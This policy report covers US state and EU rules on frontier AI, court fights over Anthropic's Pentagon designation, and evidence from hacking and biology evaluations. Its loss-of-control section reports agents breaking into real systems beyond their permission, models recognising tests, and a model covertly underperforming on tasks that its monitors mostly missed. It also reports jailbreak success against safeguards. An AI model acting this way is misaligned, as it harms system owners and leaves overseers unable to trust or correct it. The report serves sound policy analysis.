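California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, places its heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, update it at least once a year, and explain any major change within 30 days. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months.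 The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A large developer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

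Under California's definition, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts even if nobody is hurt, provided that it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company whose weights were stolen might therefore not have to report the theft to California as an incident until somebody is hurt, although theft is one of the strongest signs that a capability is about to become a problem. A law meant to give early warning should count theft as an incident whether or not anyone has been hurt.

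New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). It also applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish their safety frameworks. They must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, a fifth of the time California allows. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

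Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its duties resemble those of the other two laws, but it also requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The audits matter as evidence because developers choose what to examine for their own reports, and an auditor may notice what they left out.

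The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that, and the largest developers earn far more. But a mistaken demand for a report is also a small burden, so legislatures can reasonably require these reports without evidence about any particular model.

### The European Union's steps

The EU AI Act goes further than the state laws because it ultimately allows a model to be taken off the market. Its structure resembles that of the American chemicals law because the European Commission can begin with a suspicion and gather better evidence as it goes.

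A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the computation threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by adversarial methods, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports. Companies that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (which can include the theft of weights), and ten days for a death.

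If the Commission has doubts about a model, it can use the following powers, most of them through its AI Office.

| Step | What happens | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A scientific panel of independent experts warns the AI Office | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model qualifies as a systemic risk |
| Request for information | The developer hands over documents and other information | The information is necessary to assess compliance |
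| Evaluation | The AI Office or its experts test the model, if necessary with access to source code | The documents were insufficient, or the office is investigating systemic risks, particularly after an alert |
| Mitigation | The Commission requires the developer to reduce the risk | An evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The model becomes less available or leaves the market | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |

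The Commission doesn't have to take the steps in this order. It can ask for information without an alert, for example to check that a company is complying. It can also talk to the company before demanding measures. If the company offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Read literally, the Act requires less specific evidence for withdrawal, the last step, than for mitigation, the step before it. Only mitigation requires a serious and substantiated concern, even though withdrawal does more harm if the Commission is wrong. European courts would probably correct much of this through the general principle of proportionality, which requires officials to choose the least restrictive measure that works. The developer also has a right to be heard. Still, a legislature copying this system would do better to require a serious and substantiated concern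 for withdrawal too.

The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after companies' duties began. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to €300 million for refusing access to a model or ignoring an order to withdraw it.

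### How closely courts check national security claims

Courts can make any of these standards stricter or looser by examining the government's evidence more or less closely. They usually defer more to officials on national security. In 2026, two courts took very different views of how much to defer in disputes over whether Anthropic was a security risk.

Both grew out of Anthropic's refusal to drop its restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon issued the formal designations in early March under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

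On September 25, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a case about the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in military systems was a risk covered by that law. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas.

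Katsas rejected Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon was punishing it for its views on regulating AI. In his view, the Pentagon acted because the company refused a contract term that officials considered essential. He left it to the president and the secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks". The court had shown similar deference in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war.

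Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the May hearing she called the designation a "spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticizes the majority's reading, arguing that it relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling even though Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

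A month earlier, Judge Rita Lin had ruled against the government in San Francisco. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) concerns the other statute, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that this covers covert acts such as hidden malicious code, but not a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. The 2018 law refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, which helps explain how the two courts could reach different results. The wording is probably not the only reason, because Lin also examined the facts much more skeptically.

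The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. It warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic's staff said under oath that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version first. The government offered no evidence against this. It argued instead that a future model might contain hidden flaws, but Lin pointed out that the Pentagon itself decided when to install future models. Officials also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

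Lin then compared what the government claimed with what it did. Days before he called Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which implied that the company was essential. Immediately after the designation, a senior official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The White House later discussed working with the company on Mythos. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticizing it in public.

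Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair hearing. Officials can sometimes act first and hear objections later, for example when a suspected terrorist group might move its money before a hearing. In other cases they have to give notice, disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company respond before they act. The Pentagon had not shown that it needed to act urgently, and Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's misunderstanding of the technology if asked. The appeals court reviewed the procedure under the 2018 law and decided that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion.

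The America First Policy Institute, a think tank whose senior fellow Joel Thayer filed a brief for the government in the appeals case, thought Lin had given too little weight to the military's problem. Thayer agreed that invoking "national security" should not end a court's review, but he argued that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for those who depend on its product (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, 2026). That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon could do so. It is a much weaker reason to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and the government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to order that.

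The appeals ruling may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch, and expects it will probably agree to rehear this one. By mid-November, the court had not decided whether to do so.

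Even if the ruling stands, it gives only limited support for government control over dangerous capabilities. The Pentagon was acting as a customer that didn't trust its supplier. It did not claim that Claude could help someone build a weapon, and the designation did not stop the public from using Claude. A court might well be less willing to accept an order that barred everyone from using a product, particularly if officials could not produce the tests they relied on.

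A court's patience could also depend on the type of measure. In *Trade, Tariffs, Sanctions and Security*, Evans (2026) proposes that courts defer more when the government wants to keep an enemy from getting stronger, since officials may have secret information and the president has a central role in foreign affairs. Courts would defer less when the government wants to strengthen American industry, because such measures resemble ordinary economic regulation and mostly rely on public facts. Evans treats these aims as the ends of a scale, and most cases would fall between them.

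A mild reporting duty for AI companies that the government justifies by the needs of the defense industry could face closer review than an export control that keeps a model from foreign hackers, even if the export control makes the company withdraw the model everywhere. The more intrusive measure would then, perversely, need less proof in practice, whereas the chemicals law requires more proof for more intrusive measures.

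*Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* (Tuli, 2026) offers a partial remedy by proposing that courts distinguish genuine security judgments from pretexts before they defer. Judges can do some of this without second-guessing secret intelligence, as Lin did when she compared the Pentagon's warnings with its conduct. If officials restricted one company's model because of its hacking ability, for instance, a court could ask whether they had also restricted a competitor's model that did equally well on the same tests.

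## What tests, trials and incidents show about current models

At the end of 2026, officials who wanted to restrict a frontier model had far more evidence than Biden's officials had in 2023. Capability tests show what a model can do under controlled conditions. Trials with volunteers measure how much a model helps people. Incidents show what attackers, and sometimes the models themselves, have done to real systems. For hacking, officials have plenty of tests and a growing record of incidents. For biological weapons, they have to rely on tests and trials, whose results conflict. For loss of control, they have a handful of incidents and some behavioral tests with conflicting results.

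### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023. Its simpler tests are puzzles in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". Its harder tests, called cyber ranges, are simulated computer networks that a model must break into through a long series of connected steps.

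AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level puzzles, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested Mythos on The Last Ones, a range that involves the 32-step attack on a company network that Ball and Frazier cited. Mythos completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

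Mythos failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. AISI warned against reading much into this, because the model got stuck in ordinary computer systems before reaching that equipment. A month later, a newer version of Mythos solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Even an unchanged model can fail repeatedly by chance, since one with a true success rate of 10% on a task will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

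AISI had also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), and Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit. An attacker who used more tokens could expect better results. Limits like this are a common reason tests understate a model's ability.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos by completing The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI saw this as part of a trend in which models increasingly gain hacking ability from general improvements in programming and autonomy, without being trained for it. Restricting Mythos alone would therefore have given a regulator a few weeks before another model reached the same level.

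The network in The Last Ones had weak security and no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system, and it began building harder ranges.

### The hardest range

The hardest of these, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. A model starts with a computer on the network but no passwords, and is told only to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI says it did not plant a way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

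AISI published results for three OpenAI models on December 1, 2026. The run counts come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost less than two hours of work by a human specialist charging $100 an hour. Twelve successes in twelve runs are unlikely to be luck, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would succeed in all twelve only about one time in twenty.

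AISI also saw the models form hypotheses about the protected systems, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its earlier ranges. This makes it harder to argue that the models were only repeating attacks from their training data.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the report's many caveats. Most of them mean that the test was easier than an attack on a well-run company:

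- OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off.
- Automated protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them.
- One of the usual Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.
- A mistake in setting up the network let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

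The last of these matters most, because the models skipped a stage that AISI had meant to be part of the test. But the attack was harder in other ways, because the simulated company had no employees to trick and no forgotten old software, both of which real attackers often exploit. AISI also thought that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results.

Because the safeguards were off, the test measures what someone could do with stolen weights or after getting past every safeguard, not what an ordinary customer can do. AISI didn't test how much the models would help a human attacker, so Zero Energy is evidence of capability rather than uplift.

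These results go out of date quickly. AISI estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. If models can handle one-hour tasks now, in a year they would handle tasks of about three hours at the slower rate and about six hours at the faster one. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

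### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an internal policy that ranks dangerous capabilities. Its highest level for hacking is "Critical". A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them, all without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

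In August 2026, OpenAI said that early results for GPT-6 Astra were so strong that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by September 1 the company had decided the model did meet the threshold, the first to do so. Officials should treat these as very different statements. A company that can't rule out a danger may have good evidence of one, or it may have no tests left that are hard enough to rule it out. The September statement was a positive finding, and OpenAI described the evidence for it.

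Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to write attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it made a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have learned from its training data. In separate assessments led by experts, it broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

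Outside tests suggest that the model still had limits. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes its trials on real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the top category. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels may not be a good guide to how difficult the challenges are for models.

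AISI concluded that its Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The results fit the second condition best, because the models received only a goal and worked out the rest themselves. They are weaker evidence for the first condition, which concerns many real systems. OpenAI's definition is also too vague to copy into a law, because it doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how much protection makes a target "hardened".

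OpenAI's Critical rating describes a model's ability before safeguards. OpenAI can still consider a model with that rating safe enough to sell, and it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with one in November. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around refusals, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made ten would have about a six-in-ten chance of getting at least one through. The real chance is hard for anyone outside OpenAI to work out, but it could be much lower, because one person's attempts tend to fail for the same reason and OpenAI also uses filters and monitors accounts.

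### What attackers have done so far

Software makers and researchers had recorded more than 100,000 security flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

If the figures are right, attackers exploited about twice as many different flaws as the year before, even though the share exploited held steady at 1.4%. That share of 100,000 is 1,400 flaws, while the same share of the 2025 total is fewer than 700. However, the surge in recorded flaws is partly good news, because somebody has reported each one and software makers can fix them, whereas criminals don't report the flaws they find.

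*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported in early November that British officials had not yet seen exploitation rise as much as the number of flaws found. This can be consistent with the VulnCheck figures if the officials were counting attacks, because attackers can use one flaw for a single break-in or for thousands. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, still expected many more incidents within months because AI was making it possible to find and exploit old weaknesses on a huge scale.

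Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It added that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no ability they would typically lack. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In the marginal risk formula, AI seems so far to have raised the number of attempts more than the damage from each success. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change what they want.

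The NCSC's account is weaker evidence against any particular frontier model. The NCSC blames cheap open models and people who illegally resell access to commercial ones, and a shutdown order for Mythos or Astra would not affect the open models. AISI found that in 2025 open models, whose weights are published, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, and that the gap had narrowed by early 2026. Even if the gap were still 6 to 10 months, an open equivalent of Mythos would be available between October 2026 and February 2027. But AISI warned that its finding could not be used to predict whether open models would match the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had made.

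A cluster of outages in November shows how easily officials could blame AI for failures with other causes and treat them as an emergency. Between November 11 and 17, systems failed at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). AI may have contributed indirectly, because organizations were rushing to repair flaws that AI had found, and hurried repairs can break things. The director of national intelligence attributed the security agency's outage to such repairs.

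The evidence shows that the best models can break into a reasonably well-protected network without human help when nobody is defending it, and that they can find unknown flaws in widely used kinds of software. Attackers' growing use of AI is also well documented. But no published test shows that a model can beat a competent team of defenders, and no public record yet connects a frontier model with harm on the scale described in California's law. The evidence behind the June directive on Fable 5 is disputed, but the case for taking AI hacking seriously doesn't depend on it. The NCSC called the Zero Energy results "a major step change" and wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI changes every organization's risk calculation.

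### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Models do very well on written tests of biology. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks specialized questions about solving laboratory problems, the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%. Virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1%, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

Novices also benefit from AI when the task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. On the virology test, those with AI scored 27.7% and the others 5.1%. The novices with AI did better on average than the virologists in the original study, although the two studies may not be strictly comparable. Across all eight sets of tasks, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Other papers often quote this result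 as "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy with AI was about three and a half times as high as without it.

These results could mean that AI lets an untrained person do a virologist's work, or only that it helps people answer questions. A laboratory trial was the natural way to find out.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with no instructions beyond a goal for each task. The three main tasks stood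 in for the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus used in the trial was harmless.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to be evidence that AI made people worse at the tasks.

The trial also doesn't show that AI made no difference. The researchers designed it assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

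The smaller results mostly favored AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, and a tenfold benefit from these models is very unlikely.

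The trial also suggests why good test scores didn't lead to good laboratory work. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices didn't know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although one could have helped a model identify what had gone wrong.

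The trial understates the risk in some ways. The volunteers had four hours of training in using AI and could work only during sessions, whereas a determined attacker could practice for months. The models were also about a year and a half old by December 2026. The trial overstates the risk in other ways. The volunteers had a working laboratory that stocked the right materials, and an attacker would have to get both without attracting attention. The volunteers also never had to combine the tasks into one project.

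The result surprised experts. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed alongside the trial had expected 12% of people to succeed without AI and 27% with it. One of the trial's researchers wrote in reflections published by METR (2026) that several people had since lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. The results also brought forecasters' views closer together, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasters thought that if a future trial found AI made novices five times as successful, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. A regulator could use an estimate like that to decide in advance which trial result should lead to tighter rules.

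Earlier trials were much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares them:

| Trial | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024, mixed weapons topics | 30 experts | No significant benefit |
| Anthropic, 2025, laboratory work | 8 | No evidence of a benefit |
| Pilot study, 2025, laboratory work | 10 | Leaned toward AI, but too small to tell |
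| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026 | 57 novices | Large benefit on computer tasks |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026, laboratory work | 153 novices | No significant benefit on the main measure |

The framework's comparison also includes a trial of two Claude models from 2025. The reported benefits were larger, at 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4, but these are simple ratios with no significance test.

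In a newer trial, from November 2026, the AI company Reflection asked novices to write a plan for reconstructing a virus. Some used the company's then-unreleased Beam model, and others used an existing model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company wanted to know Beam's marginal risk. California's law doesn't allow a comparison with another model, but a government could use one when deciding whether to block a product. However, the trial was small, involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result, so it can't rule out much. Reflection had only begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

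For biological weapons, the evidence shows that models have expert-level knowledge and help novices a great deal with written tasks, but not that they make novices much more successful in the laboratory, though the only large trial tested models that are now old. Trained scientists might gain more from AI than novices do, because they can tell a good answer from a bad one. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be considerably harder to run. Developers used to cite their models' below-expert results on written tests as evidence that the models weren't dangerous. They can no longer do so, which is one reason a developer may say that it can't rule out a risk that nobody has demonstrated.

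### Models acting without permission

Until recently, evidence about loss of control came mostly from artificial tests. In 2026, models started breaking into real systems that nobody had asked them to access.

During one of OpenAI's hacking tests, agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to improve security. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. AISI also had to publish a report on unauthorized behavior by an agent in one of its own tests, and later described changes to make its test systems more secure.

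In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government didn't find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". California's 15-day reporting rule might not have led to earlier disclosure, because it covers a loss of control only if someone is hurt.

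In the security evaluations, people had told the models to attack a target, and the models attacked the wrong one. This is a different failure from a model launching an attack without being told to, and developers can prevent much of it by keeping test computers off the internet. Still, the incidents show that unauthorized attacks happen outside thought experiments.

Tests give conflicting results on whether newer models behave better. OpenAI set up traps based on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none, so OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Four weeks later, AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models on the software supply chain (software that other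 programs depend on).

Both findings can be correct because the tests put the model in different situations. OpenAI had also designed its traps around a failure it already knew about and was working to prevent. Good behavior in one kind of trap is therefore only weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

Models also increasingly recognize tests. OpenAI reports in its documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. A model that knows this might follow rules it would otherwise break.

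A model might also hide what it can do. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items in coding tasks described as research on making AI more capable. When OpenAI described matching tasks as safety research, the model completed about 10%. The model didn't say that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the drop. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, many of which involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors.

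This matters for tests of dangerous capabilities, since a model could have similar doubts about helping with a weapon. The problem affects failures much more than successes, because a model can pretend it's unable to break into a network but can't pretend to have broken in. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the Zero Energy results, but it does apply to a low score on a biology test or a perfect record in a behavior test.

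The evidence on loss of control shows that current models sometimes exceed their permissions and can get into real systems when they do, and that developers don't always notice. It includes no case of a model escaping its developer's control for long, copying itself to keep running, or causing serious harm. The strongest reason for concern is that the models most capable of hacking are also the ones whose behavior is hardest to test.

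### Who produces the evidence

Much of this evidence comes from the companies that sell the models. OpenAI defined Critical, ran most of the tests, decided that Astra met the threshold and judged its own safeguards good enough for release. Such a company has reasons to overstate the danger, since a frightening rating advertises a powerful product, and to understate it, since a low rating saves the cost of extra safeguards. Its statements are most believable when they hurt its business or embarrass it. For example, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened safeguards, and it told customers in its report on underperformance that its model sometimes did worse work without disclosing it.

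AISI has no product to sell, but it depends on developers for access to unreleased models and for versions without safeguards. It had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13 for the Zero Energy tests. By early December it had published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, although it expected to test other companies' models later. If a government had restricted Astra based on these results, a court could not have checked whether the government was treating Anthropic or Google the same way.

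Industry also helped fund the laboratory trial through the Frontier Model Forum, which had a seat on the trial's advisory board. The researchers said funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. They registered their main measure before the trial began, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. These precautions make it much harder for a funder to influence the outcome, and a regulator could require them of any company that wants to rely on its own trial.

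Even a well-run trial can mislead people who don't know its details. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that the results depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they do, and that people often rely on trials without understanding where the trials' assumptions stop applying. For example, someone could cite the trial by Hong and colleagues as proof that AI doesn't help with biological weapons, although it tested only novices using 2025 models.

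Good trials are also slow. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while the volunteers were working. Its $1.9 million cost was less of a problem, at 0.4% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer under California's law. The researcher writing for METR suggested running such trials about every six months and using quicker written tests for the models released in between. If a trial found a serious risk, developers could strengthen the safeguards on models they still controlled, but not on models whose weights they had already published. For a model whose weights will be published, the trial would therefore have to come before publication.

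## The 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the United States government forced Anthropic to take two frontier models offline. Officials declared no emergency, published no evidence and held no hearing. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter late on a Friday afternoon, and customers had lost access to Fable 5 by about ten that evening.

### The voluntary review that came first

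Ten days earlier, on June 2, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review of new models. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House had planned a signing ceremony in May but called it off about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already in the air. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning and reportedly passed on an industry worry that a "voluntary" review could turn into a licensing requirement and slow American companies down. The signed order allows 30 days for the review, down from 90 in the May draft.

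Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to design the review. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking abilities pass a certain threshold. If it is, the developer can give officials early access and help them choose which partners get access next. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models qualify, so a developer can't tell from public documents whether its model will qualify.

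As Just Security pointed out, Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing requirement without a statute, so the order gave up little by disclaiming that power. The disclaimer is also narrower than it sounds, because another clause preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those laws before the review existed.

### From release to shutdown

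Anthropic released both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday, June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with government officials before the release and received their approval, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

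Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details.

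In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a license before supplying either model to "any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located" (News Times, 2026). The order covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

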